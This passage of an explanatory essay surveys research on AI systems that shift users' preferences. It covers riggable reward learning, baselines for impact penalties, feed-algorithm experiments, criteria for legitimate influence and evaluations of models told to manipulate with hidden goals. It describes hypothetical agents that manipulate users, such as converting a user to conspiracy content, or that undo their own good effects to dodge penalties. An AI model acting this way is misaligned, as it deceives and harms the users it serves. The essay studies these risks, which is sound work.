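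The paper proves that an agent with an unriggable learning process, if it plans optimally, never accepts a guaranteed loss by every standard it might adopt. Any riggable process leads to such a loss under some reassignment of the reward functions. A learner that is influenceable but unriggable can still be led astray, as the third situation and the chess example show.

The counterfactual agent's good results depend heavily on how the researchers scored the agents. Its default policy leads to the mother, and the researchers scored every agent by the mother's answer, so it could not pursue the wrong goal. If the father were the better judge, the ranking in the third situation would reverse, with the standard agent averaging 5.2 and the counterfactual agent only 2.25. The experiment shows how much rigging can lower an agent's score when the designers have already identified the right person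 to ask.

An assistant can manipulate what it learns about a user's preferences without choosing whom to ask. *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* gives the example of a person and an AI system making dinner together. The system asks questions to find out what the person wants, but its remarks about how healthy or popular the dishes are could change the answer. It could use these remarks to steer the person towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

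### Two ways to give up meat

The counterfactual agent is protected against rigging, but Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it may ignore a real update that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Suppose the safe policy in the rocks-and-diamonds grid is to stand still. Under that policy, the agent would never pass the user, so the user would never correct the mistake in the reward function. The counterfactual agent therefore gathers rocks. It keeps gathering them even if it happens to walk past the user and the user corrects the reward function, because the user would not have made that correction if the agent had stood still.

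An invented example shows how the different objectives treat a user who has really changed their mind. Nadia eats meat, and an assistant plans her dinners. Like other meat-eaters, she rates a meat dinner at 5 and a vegetarian one at 3. If she became a vegetarian, she would rate the meat dinner at −10 and the vegetarian one at 5. Without an assistant, one in ten users like her would give up meat this year.

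A friend lends Nadia a book about farming, without any influence from the assistant, and she gives up meat after reading it. The initial-reward agent keeps planning dinners with meat, but the agent with two worlds switches to vegetarian ones because it can infer that the friend would have lent her the book whatever the assistant did.

The natural-shifts agent also plans a meat dinner, because its formula uses the odds as they stood at the start and ignores what has since happened to Nadia. A meat dinner scores $0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 10 = 3.5$ and a vegetarian one $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 5 = 3.2$. So the agent has to work out which changes this particular user would have gone through without it, not just which changes users typically would.

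Now suppose there was no book. Nadia asks the assistant for cheap sources of protein, and its accurate answer mentions how farms keep chickens. She checks the facts, thinks about them for a month and gives up meat. A year later, she is still glad she did. In the world without the assistant, she never asked the question and still eats meat. Even the agent with two worlds therefore plans meals with meat for her, because it follows the preferences she has in that world.

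| Why Nadia gave up meat | Initial preferences | Natural shifts | Two worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's book | Meat | Meat | Vegetarian |
| The assistant's accurate answer | Meat | Meat | Meat |
| False claims by the assistant | Meat | Meat | Meat |

The last two rows are identical. With all three agents, the user has to argue with her assistant about dinner. An objective that disregards every change the agent causes also disregards those the user has good reason to endorse.

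If designers count a change whenever the user approves of it afterwards, they will also count Bob's conversion, because converted Bob approves of it. In the DR-MDP, an agent that scores everything by the user's final preferences has reason to convert Bob even when it plans only one step ahead, since converted Bob rates that step at 100 and the original Bob would rate doing nothing at 10.

The gap between the two Nadias is likely to grow. An assistant that she uses every day affects which articles she sees, how much free time she has and perhaps whom she meets. After ten years, it would have influenced most of her opinions at least slightly. The Nadia who never had an assistant might live in another city and have other friends, and the real Nadia would have little reason to want her dinner chosen according to that other Nadia's preferences.

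### When the agent should ignore the user

Defenders of these designs can reply that an agent should sometimes ignore what its user now wants. Everitt and colleagues point out that ignoring an update does no harm if the update is wrong. If the assistant won Nadia over with false claims, refusing to act on her new preference removes its reward for making those claims. Similar reasoning applies to a converted Bob who demands more conspiracy content.

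Users may also ask for this protection themselves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because that satisfies her more reliably than nagging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start. An initial-reward agent would keep following her first instruction.

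The reply is strongest when the user has asked the agent in advance to hold firm, as Alice did. It is weaker as a defence of ignoring everyone's later preferences, because the agent doesn't check whether an update is wrong. Under the two-world design, it checks only whether the user would have made the update anyway. The design therefore excludes the agent's good influence as well as its bad influence, but allows both kinds from everyone else. If a stranger online had told Nadia the same falsehoods, she would have believed them in both worlds, and the agent would have accepted her new preference.

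The learning agent that judges how informative each update is could ignore both its own effect on Nadia and the stranger's, but only if its designers' model of people reliably distinguishes deception from a sincere change of mind.

Designers could let the user overrule the agent when it ignores them. But according to *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an unriggable one have to settle much of it in advance. Everitt and colleagues' combined design allows such changes. With that design, Nadia could insist on vegetarian dinners, but Bob, once converted, could use the same override to get his conspiracy content.

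## Choosing the baseline against which influence is measured

The agents that planned Nadia's dinners disagreed because each compared her with a different baseline: Nadia when she first switched the assistant on, an average user like her, or Nadia as she would have been without an assistant. Any claim that an agent has influenced someone depends on a comparison like this. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses the no-op policy, under which the agent takes no action, as its baseline. Other baselines are possible, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same act. Nothing about the agent shows which baseline is right, so designers have to choose one, based partly on how they think people's preferences ought to develop.

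### One tutor and six baselines

In an invented example, a 13-year-old pupil rates their interest in science at 3 out of 10. After a year with an AI tutor, they rate it at 7. The tutor was accurate and its lessons were good. The table shows how interested the pupil would be under each of six baselines, and the tutor's influence relative to each.

| Baseline | Interest under the baseline | Tutor's influence |
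|---|---|---|
| The pupil's preferences at the start | 3 | +4 |
| No-op policy: the tutor never responds | 2 | +5 |
| Random recommender: lessons drawn at random from the school's library | 4 | +3 |
| Trusted default policy: lessons in the order of the syllabus | 5 | +2 |
| Human professional: a good human tutor | 7 | 0 |
| Idealised informed pupil: one who knows what studying science is like and where it leads | 8 | −1 |

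The tutor has influenced the pupil a great deal relative to the second baseline, not at all relative to the fifth, and too little relative to the sixth. If the designers penalise the tutor for every point of distance from the baseline, and the tutor can choose where the pupil ends up, it would aim for the number in the middle column. With the no-op baseline, it would let the pupil's interest fade to 2.

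Starting preferences are the easiest baseline to record. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using them when designers expect the delicate state to change relatively little. That may be a fair assumption for a week of film recommendations, but it is a poor one for a teenager's year at school, where using starting preferences as the baseline leads to lock-in.

The no-op policy allows for changes that would have happened anyway, such as this pupil's fading interest. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) mentions two definitions of doing nothing: the agent always takes an action that has no effect, or nobody ever switches the agent on. If the tutor is switched on but silent, the pupil sees a blank screen and their interest falls to 2. If the school had never installed the tutor, it might have hired a human tutor, and the pupil's interest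 would have reached 7. The tutor's influence is therefore either 5 points or none, depending on which definition the designers choose.

Carroll and colleagues couldn't observe how preferences would develop if users could see all the available content, process it and choose freely, so they used a random recommender as a stand-in. Random recommendations remove the recommender's own choices, but not the choices of whoever stocked the catalogue. If nine-tenths of the school's library is about sport, a random recommender mostly shows the pupil sport. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, random recommendations also moved users' tastes, in the opposite direction from the recommenders that maximised engagement.

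Farquhar and colleagues prefer a trusted default policy as the baseline, but somebody still has to decide which policy deserves trust. A school syllabus, for example, reflects its writers' views about what pupils should care about. If designers take the agent's own policy as the default, the path-specific objective in Farquhar and colleagues' formula becomes ordinary reward maximisation again, and the control incentive returns.

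*Constructive Alignment* argues that the right baseline varies with culture and with the user's stage of development. It may be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. Comparing an AI with a human tutor is a sensible way to test whether replacing a person with a machine changes how much pupils are influenced, but it counts whatever influence is normal in the profession as zero. By the same method, an AI sales assistant could put heavy pressure on its customers and still have no measured influence, because human sales staff do the same.

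The last baseline resembles a tradition in philosophy that judges what is good for people by what they would want if they were fully informed and thought clearly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* classes such an objective as a "privileged reward" and points out that designers need a normative view to identify the right preferences. Designers also can't put anyone in the ideal state and ask what they want. In the example, the figure of 8 is based on the assumption that the pupil learns all about science. A pupil who also knew what it was like to be a good cellist might settle on 4.

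All six numbers in the middle column could be accurate, because each measures something different. Comparison with the first baseline shows whether the pupil has changed, with the second whether the tutor's lessons made a difference, and with the fifth whether it mattered that the tutor was a machine. A complete record of the tutor's code, objective and lessons would help researchers calculate the tutor's influence against each baseline, but wouldn't help them choose which baseline to use.

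The tutor's purpose doesn't fix a single baseline, because that purpose comes from the people who deploy it. A school that wants it to do a human tutor's job might compare it with a human tutor, but a school that bought the same software to keep pupils quiet during lunch might reasonably compare it with an empty room.

### Starting the comparison once or at every step

Designers also have to decide when the comparison starts. Most of the relevant work concerns physical side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper gives the agent a total reward of

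$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state $s$ is from it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The paper tests three baselines in small simulated worlds.

The first baseline is the state of the world at the start. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who will eat it if it reaches them. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so with two of the three ways of measuring distance from the baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. A tutor that tries to stop a pupil's tastes from changing on their own makes the same mistake.

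The second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. This prevents interference, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it can cause a problem called offsetting. In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it to destruction. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. With several of the distance measures, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

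The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is updated at every step. It compares the present state with what would have happened if the agent had acted normally until the most recent step and then done nothing. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing it. None of the agents with this baseline put the vase back.

A tutor could offset its good effects in the same way. Suppose it can raise or lower a pupil's interest in science by 0.1 points per lesson, and the interest would otherwise stay level. There are 40 lessons, with an exam after the twentieth. Interested pupils do better in the exam, so the tutor raises the pupil's interest by 2 points beforehand. After every lesson, it receives a penalty equal to the distance between the pupil's interest and the baseline. The table shows its penalty over the 20 lessons after the exam.

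| What the tutor does after the exam | Penalty with a fixed baseline | Penalty with a renewed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the pupil's interest alone | 40 | 0 |
| Gradually reduces it to the original level | 19 | 2 |

With the fixed baseline, the tutor avoids losing 21 points by making the pupil bored with science again, but it has no reason to do so if the baseline is renewed.

However, the renewed baseline lets small shifts accumulate. Suppose the designers allow shifts of up to 0.2 points per lesson, measured from where the pupil would be if the tutor had skipped that lesson. The tutor could then add 0.1 points in each of the 40 lessons and move the pupil by 4 points without exceeding the limit. A recommender could shift someone's political views in the same way, because each day's baseline would already include the effects of previous days.

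Adding up the changes across steps instead of limiting each one helps, but the agent is still penalized only once for each change. If a converted user provides a little extra engagement every day, the extra eventually outweighs that single penalty. With a fixed baseline, the penalty continues for as long as the user remains changed.

A renewed baseline also needs a way to deal with delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, nothing breaks right away, and by the time the vase does break, the baseline already includes its destruction. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) address this by forecasting what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on and penalizing it for the damage in advance.

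*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) identifies a gap in this remedy. In its example, an agent has to leave a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The forecast penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it closes the door afterwards. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. A fixed baseline compares the result with what would have happened if the agent had stayed at home, where the vase is intact, so the agent closes the door.

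Something similar could happen if a recommender got a user to join a group whose messages would gradually change the user's views. With a renewed baseline and a forecast, the recommender would be penalized when the user joined, but it would gain nothing by later suggesting that they leave.

The 2018 paper favoured the renewed baseline, and the 2020 paper recommends the fixed one. Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020) in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, treats this as a trade-off between properties that designers want. An agent should undo damage that it caused along the way, but not the result it was supposed to achieve. Designers have to decide whether the pupil's interest was part of the tutor's job or a by-product before they can tell which of these the tutor is undoing when it dampens that interest.

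Renewing the baseline can also make inaction a very poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. At almost any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, a tutor that stopped halfway through an explanation might leave the pupil more confused than before the lesson, and even a misleading end to the explanation could look harmless by comparison.

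### Newest first

Experiments need a real comparison group, and no platform can show people a feed that nobody has arranged. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* reports that researchers studying how platforms amplify content have perhaps most often used a reverse-chronological feed as the baseline, while others have used other recommenders, random recommendations or no platform at all. Showing the newest posts first rewards accounts for posting often, so it isn't neutral even though it ignores what the user likes.

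In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users around the 2020 US election. For three months, some participants kept the normal algorithmic feed and others got a chronological one. The chronological group spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. The researchers found no significant difference in polarisation or political knowledge.

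The chronological feed therefore had substantial effects of its own on what people saw. With that feed as the baseline, Facebook's algorithm appears to protect people from untrustworthy sources and expose them to incivility. With the algorithm as the baseline, the same data make the chronological feed appear to have the opposite effects.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm during the experiment, around the election, to limit false claims of voter fraud. The comparison may therefore make the usual algorithm look better at filtering misinformation than it is.

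A different baseline can also change whether a product appears to polarise people. *Constructive Alignment* describes an experiment before the 2018 US election in which people stopped using Facebook. They followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. The two experiments are compatible because one tested an algorithm and the other a whole platform, in different years. But if asked whether its product polarises people, a company could truthfully cite the first experiment, and its critics could cite the second.

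A chronological baseline gives a less favourable picture of the algorithm on X, formerly Twitter. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm selected for users with those they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users didn't prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown them more posts they already agreed with. Even a feed based on users' stated wishes, which might seem the most respectful baseline, pushes them in some direction.

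*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that timing matters. In 2023, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. For people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, including opinions about the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

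Part of the explanation seems to be that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was gone. This resembles the open door in Krakovna and colleagues' example. An auditor who switched the algorithm off for its present users would find little political influence, because a chronological feed would go on showing them the accounts that the algorithm had led them to. An auditor who compared them with people who had never used the algorithm would find more. (The users had chosen their original settings themselves, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the asymmetry.)

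### Defaults in definitions of harm

Designers would still need a baseline if they asked only whether the agent has harmed the user, rather than how much it has influenced them, because definitions of harm need defaults too. Researchers disagree about what kind of default to use.

*Counterfactual Harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action. Its example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, because half of those the first treatment doesn't help recover anyway. But if the default is no treatment, the second treatment harms the 10% of patients who die from it and would have lived without it, while the first harms nobody.

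This captures something that survival rates miss, but it depends on the default, meaning what the doctor was supposed to do. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who refuses to treat anyone harms nobody. If the default is the first treatment, the same doctor harms 30% of patients, because half would die untreated and the treatment would have cured 60% of those.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a default utility, which is a default level of well-being for the person affected. On this account, an act harms someone only if it causes an outcome worse than both the default and an alternative outcome. This helps to separate harming someone from failing to benefit them. If the default is ordinary contentment, a tutor that leaves a contented pupil without a passion for science hasn't harmed them. The same tutor may have harmed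 them if every pupil is entitled to an inspiring education. The result therefore depends on the default, which someone still has to choose.

Beckers and colleagues' definition has an advantage when several agents would have done the same thing. Suppose a recommender persuades a user of a falsehood, and a rival would otherwise have done so an hour later. Compared with its own absence, the first recommender has made no lasting difference. The same would be true of the rival if the first recommender were its backup, so this simple comparison could find that no recommender on the market has any influence. The definition builds on Halpern's theory of actual causation, which can identify causes even when a backup was ready. An influence measure based on the no-op policy alone can miss them.

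Neither definition can replace a baseline for preferences, though, because both need a utility function that ranks outcomes for the person. Designers classify preferences as delicate largely because they have no ranking they trust, so they can't say whether a pupil who has come to prefer physics to history is better or worse off.

### Deciding what is delicate

Designers need a baseline only for the parts of the world they have classed as delicate. If the school treats interest in science as an ordinary educational outcome, it can reward the tutor for raising it and doesn't need any of the six baselines. If the school treats that interest as delicate, it either gives the tutor no reward for increasing it or penalizes the tutor for doing so. The school therefore has to decide whether the tutor should have an incentive to influence the pupil's interest before it chooses a baseline.

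The lack of a trusted ranking is one reason to class something as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers may also leave something out of the reward on purpose, to preserve a division of roles. For example, a society may ask judges to apply the law without regard to political consequences. These two reasons call for different evidence, and two reasonable teams could apply them differently.

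In their recommender simulation, Farquhar and colleagues classed users' tastes as delicate but not their loyalty. That choice is debatable, because a designer worried about compulsive use could have classed both as delicate. The recommenders would then have had no incentive to make people come back, and a measure of influence would have covered how often users returned as well as what they liked.

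*Constructive Alignment* also separates preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. The tutor might make the pupil look forward to Tuesday's experiment, plan to take physics, or start to think of themselves as a scientist. Many parents would welcome the first but have doubts about a company's software trying to bring about the third. If the designers class only identity and values as delicate, the tutor can be rewarded for making lessons exciting. But weekly excitement may lead a pupil to think of themselves as a scientist, so the boundary could be hard to maintain.

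### A convention can be enough

Defenders of baselines can accept all this and reply that measurements don't need a neutral zero. Mapmakers measure heights from an agreed sea level, though they could have chosen another reference point. Similarly, Krakovna and colleagues (2020) claim only that their baseline represents what happens by default, not what is safe or good. They use it to filter out events that the agent didn't cause.

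A baseline chosen by convention works well for comparing systems when every plausible baseline ranks them in the same order. For example, Carroll and colleagues' two safe shifts gave their four recommenders different scores but the same ranking, so an operator could choose among the recommenders without knowing which baseline was right.

In the tutor example, a second tutor that raised the pupil's interest to 9 would be at least as far from each of the six baselines as the tutor that raised it to 7, so the second tutor has no less influence than the first whichever baseline is used. But a third tutor that left the pupil's interest at 4 would be closer than the first to the starting preferences and further from what a human tutor would have achieved. The school therefore has to choose a baseline and defend it before it can say whether the first or the third tutor influences pupils less.

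A baseline chosen by convention can also be enough for monitoring. Suppose a platform keeps a randomly chosen group of users on a chronological feed for years. If the gap between them and everyone else suddenly widens, something has changed, even though neither feed is neutral. The platform would need to keep the same people in the group, since newcomers would bring habits they had acquired from the algorithmic feed.

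The choice of baseline matters more when an agent is penalised for departing from it than when an auditor uses it only to measure influence, because the agent then has a reason to reproduce the baseline's faults. This is why the tutor with the no-op baseline lets the pupil's interest fade. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline, though suited to limiting manipulation, is inadequate when a person's preferences are already developing in a harmful direction, as with addiction or discrimination. An agent that stayed close to that baseline would let an addict's cravings develop much as they would have without it.

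A school could reduce this risk by publishing its baseline, letting parents and pupils challenge it, and checking the tutor's effects against other baselines that the tutor wasn't trained on. If pupils stay close to the syllabus baseline but end up far less interested in science than pupils with human tutors, the school can investigate why the two baselines disagree. It would still have to decide whether the human tutors were inspiring their pupils or pushing them.

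## Permitting only some kinds of influence

Some researchers think designers should decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and leave the agent free to use those, rather than try to remove every incentive to influence users. Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* describes the aim as AI systems that neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. Removing the incentive helps only with avoiding illegitimate changes.

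Several criteria for acceptable influence are available, and three invented cases help to test them.

- A tutor gives accurate, exciting lessons and raises a pupil's interest in science from 3 to 7 out of 10.
- A therapy chatbot gets Charlie, who approves of some of his unhealthy habits of thought, to question them.
- A shopping assistant that earns commission talks a customer who wanted a £20 kettle into wanting a £300 coffee machine. Everything it tells her is true, and a month later she says she loves the machine.

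Most people would probably allow the first two and have doubts about the third.

### Whether the user can steer the change

Ammann judges a change of values by how it comes about, not by whether the new values are good. A person judges by different standards before and after such a change, so it is unclear which of their verdicts on the new values should count. She looks at how far the person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

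In Ammann's examples, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to it and going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love jazz. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't, although they end up with the same taste. Finley comes to love jazz because a recommender keeps showing videos about it. Ammann treats this as a mixed case, because nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to appreciate jazz and the platform may have made it harder to stop watching.

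By Ammann's account, the therapy chatbot's influence is legitimate if Charlie chose to use it and can end a session when he likes. The tutor's influence is less legitimate, because a 13-year-old usually can't walk out of a lesson. The sale looks more legitimate than compulsory schooling, because the customer opened the chat herself and could have closed it at any time. Ammann calls her account provisional and wants to test it on parenting and education.

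The criterion also excludes some changes that people might be glad of. One critic compares these to crossing a hanging bridge where it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann accepts this limitation. She would not press a button that made everyone in the world peaceful unless people could back out, because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks much worse outcomes.

### A veto for every version of the user

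*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* proposes a criterion that doesn't require anyone to judge the process. Let $\Theta$ contain every cognitive state the user could reach under some policy of the agent. For each state $\theta$, let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the average total reward policy $\pi$ would earn if the user judged every step while in that state.

The policy is unambiguously desirable if

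$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Every version of the user that could exist must consider the policy at least as good as doing nothing. Doing nothing always passes this test, so the paper adds a second condition. The agent must choose a passing policy that can't be replaced by another passing policy that is better for one version of the user and worse for none. The paper calls the two conditions together ParetoUD.

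In the paper's example of permitted help, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An assistant can encourage either career or do nothing. The ratings below are invented to fit the paper's description.

| Who is judging | Do nothing | Encourage cooking | Encourage teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided Taylor | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 2 | 10 |

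All three Taylors prefer either kind of encouragement to doing nothing, so the assistant must encourage one of the careers. The criterion doesn't determine which, and the paper breaks the tie arbitrarily.

Only inaction passes in the case of Diana, the tired woman whose AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. Over ten steps, tired Diana gives a trainer that never nudges her $10 \times 10 = 100$ points. A single nudge lowers this to $9 \times 10 - 100 = -10$, so she vetoes it. Energised Diana would rate ten steps without a nudge at −1,000 and ten nudges at 1,000, but this makes no difference because the user, in any version, can veto only actions.

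The veto also fails to prevent some harm. In the example of the man who drinks too little water, the paper's results show that a ParetoUD assistant makes him anxious so that he drinks more. Every version of him would rather drink two units a day than one, so none objects, even though he ends up less satisfied. Each version compares the two policies by its own fixed standards, so the comparison leaves out the harm of becoming more anxious. The paper marks this result as hard to assess.

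Another oddity is that an agent may be permitted to do less as it becomes more persuasive. Suppose Taylor's assistant could also talk Taylor into contented idleness. An idle Taylor would rate both careers below doing nothing, so the assistant could not encourage Taylor to pursue either one, even if it never used this ability.

ParetoUD blocks the sale of the coffee machine if the customer who came for a kettle would rather keep her £280. But it probably blocks the therapy too, since Charlie currently approves of his habits. The tutor passes only if the bored pupil prefers lessons to a silent screen. *Constructive Alignment* objects that a rule this cautious would often recommend inaction in practice, and that it makes alignment trivial. "Trivial" is a little strong, because ParetoUD requires the agent to act whenever some action passes and is an improvement, as with Taylor. *AI Alignment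 with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* accepts that the rule is conservative, and suggests that if only inaction passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

### What people want to want

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) starts from the premise that some users welcome a change in their preferences even though a recommender caused it. Counterfactual users, path-specific objectives and penalties all overlook this. Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and that designers need to learn three further kinds of preference.

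- A meta-preference is a preference about a preference, as when someone enjoys a film but wishes they didn't.
- A conative preference is about what one will like in future. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and would like to enjoy them.
- A preference-change preference is about the cause of the change. People generally welcome changes that come from their own learning, and object when someone else deliberately changes them without permission.

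On this view, a recommender does wrong if it shifts people's tastes against their wishes or keeps them stuck with tastes they want to lose. Ashton and Franklin suggest that the recommender should predict how an item would change the user and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers.

This fits the three cases fairly well. The pupil may wish that science were less dull. Charlie may approve of a habit and still want a therapist to challenge him about it. The customer never agreed to let a shop change her tastes, though asking to learn about good coffee would have counted as agreement. Telling her about the commission wouldn't be enough to make the influence acceptable, because Ashton and Franklin think people can be manipulated even when they know what is happening.

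Consent is harder to get for gradual changes. A user could reasonably accept each of 1,000 videos with tiny predicted effects but reject their combined effect. Asking about the whole series would require predicting how that particular user will change over months. Some people also have no view about what they want to like. A 13-year-old, for example, may never have thought about whether they want to enjoy physics.

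### A budget for change

Kanwal and Tran, who wrote *Constructive Alignment*, would limit the amount of influence. Their constraint compares the user's preferences under the agent's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_t = d\left(\bar\theta_t^{\,\pi},\ \bar\theta_t^{\,\pi_0}\right).$$

Here $\bar\theta_t^{\,\pi}$ is the user's average preference state at step $t$ under the agent's policy, $\bar\theta_t^{\,\pi_0}$ is the same average under the baseline, and $d$ measures the distance between them. The agent may use a policy only if

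$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \leq B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_t \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ for every step } t.$$

$B$ is the total budget for influence and $\delta_{\max}$ is the most that any one step may contribute.

Suppose the pupil's interest in science would stay at 3 under the baseline, and the tutor raises it by 0.1 points in each of 40 lessons. The distance after lesson $t$ is $0.1t$, and the distances add up to 82. Suppose also that the shopping assistant creates a craving of 5 points that lasts for two steps, just long enough for the customer to pay, which gives a total of 10. With $B = 50$ and $\delta_{\max} = 5$, the shopping assistant passes and the tutor fails. The sum counts every step at which the user remains changed, so a lasting interest uses far more of the budget than a brief craving.

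Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline. It allows a sudden jump of 5 points but not a slow rise to 6. The formula also compares averages, which can hide large effects. If a chatbot were equally likely to make a patient 4 points more trusting of other people or 4 points less, the average would match the baseline, so the measured influence would be zero.

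Other constraints in the same framework would prevent some of the influence that the budget allows. One forbids any increase in the expected factual error in the beliefs behind a user's preferences, which rules out lying about the coffee machine. Another limits conflict between a person's short-term wants and longer-term commitments, so it could block the sale if the customer is saving for a house. Kanwal and Tran let designers choose the distance measure, the limits and the baseline, and acknowledge that these choices involve value judgements.

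### Separating persuasion from manipulation

AI developers mostly describe the boundary as one between persuasion and manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to refer to manipulation or related concepts in public documents about their models. It also gives the definitions behind Google DeepMind's tests. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and offers facts, reasons and trustworthy evidence, so it succeeds only if these hold up to the person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

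Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as a harm even when it fails or turns out well. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, as they describe it, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

Researchers haven't settled on a definition of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds that possible definitions depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, each of which is hard to pin down. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) puts more weight on covertness and bypassing deliberation, whereas Ashton and Franklin don't require manipulation to be hidden.

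Google DeepMind's study tested Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. In two conditions the model had a hidden goal, such as turning the participant against the policy. In one, the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

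An AI judge then searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Both versions changed more people's beliefs about policy than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. In the other two subjects, the instructions made the model more effective on some measures. For example, more people in the health conversations switched to the supplement it favoured. Overall, the frequency of the techniques did not consistently predict whether the model succeeded.

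A rule against the eight techniques might therefore leave the model with much of its influence on policy views. People who judge influence by its process could accept that, since they don't object to honest persuasion. But the model had a hidden goal in both conditions, and Google DeepMind's definition of rational persuasion requires a transparent one. A reply with none of the eight techniques could still fail to meet that definition, and a count of the techniques wouldn't show that.

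Results in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a limit that works in one country may not work in another.

Other tests don't try to separate the two kinds of influence. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports success rates of 82.6% for GPT-5.2 and 98.8% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in an experiment on reversing attitudes. It counts any significant shift in the opinions of people or other models as successful "persuasion and manipulation". A tutor who corrected a pupil's mistake could count as a success on this measure.

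### An incentive to produce the endorsement

Designers who can't define good influence may want to ask users whether they are glad to have changed. *Constructive Alignment* includes a constraint of this kind, called reflective endorsement. It requires the user's dissatisfaction with everything that happened, judged by their final preferences, to stay below a set limit.

The main objection is that the agent helps to determine those final preferences. In the causal influence diagram, a path runs from the agent's decisions through the user's final preferences to the endorsement and then to the score, so the agent can again have a control incentive. Making endorsement a constraint instead of a reward doesn't remove the problem, because an agent that can get users to approve afterwards can carry out plans that the constraint would otherwise forbid. Elsa may be grateful to the cult, converted Bob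 is happy with his conspiracy theories, and the customer loves her coffee machine, so all three might approve of how they were influenced.

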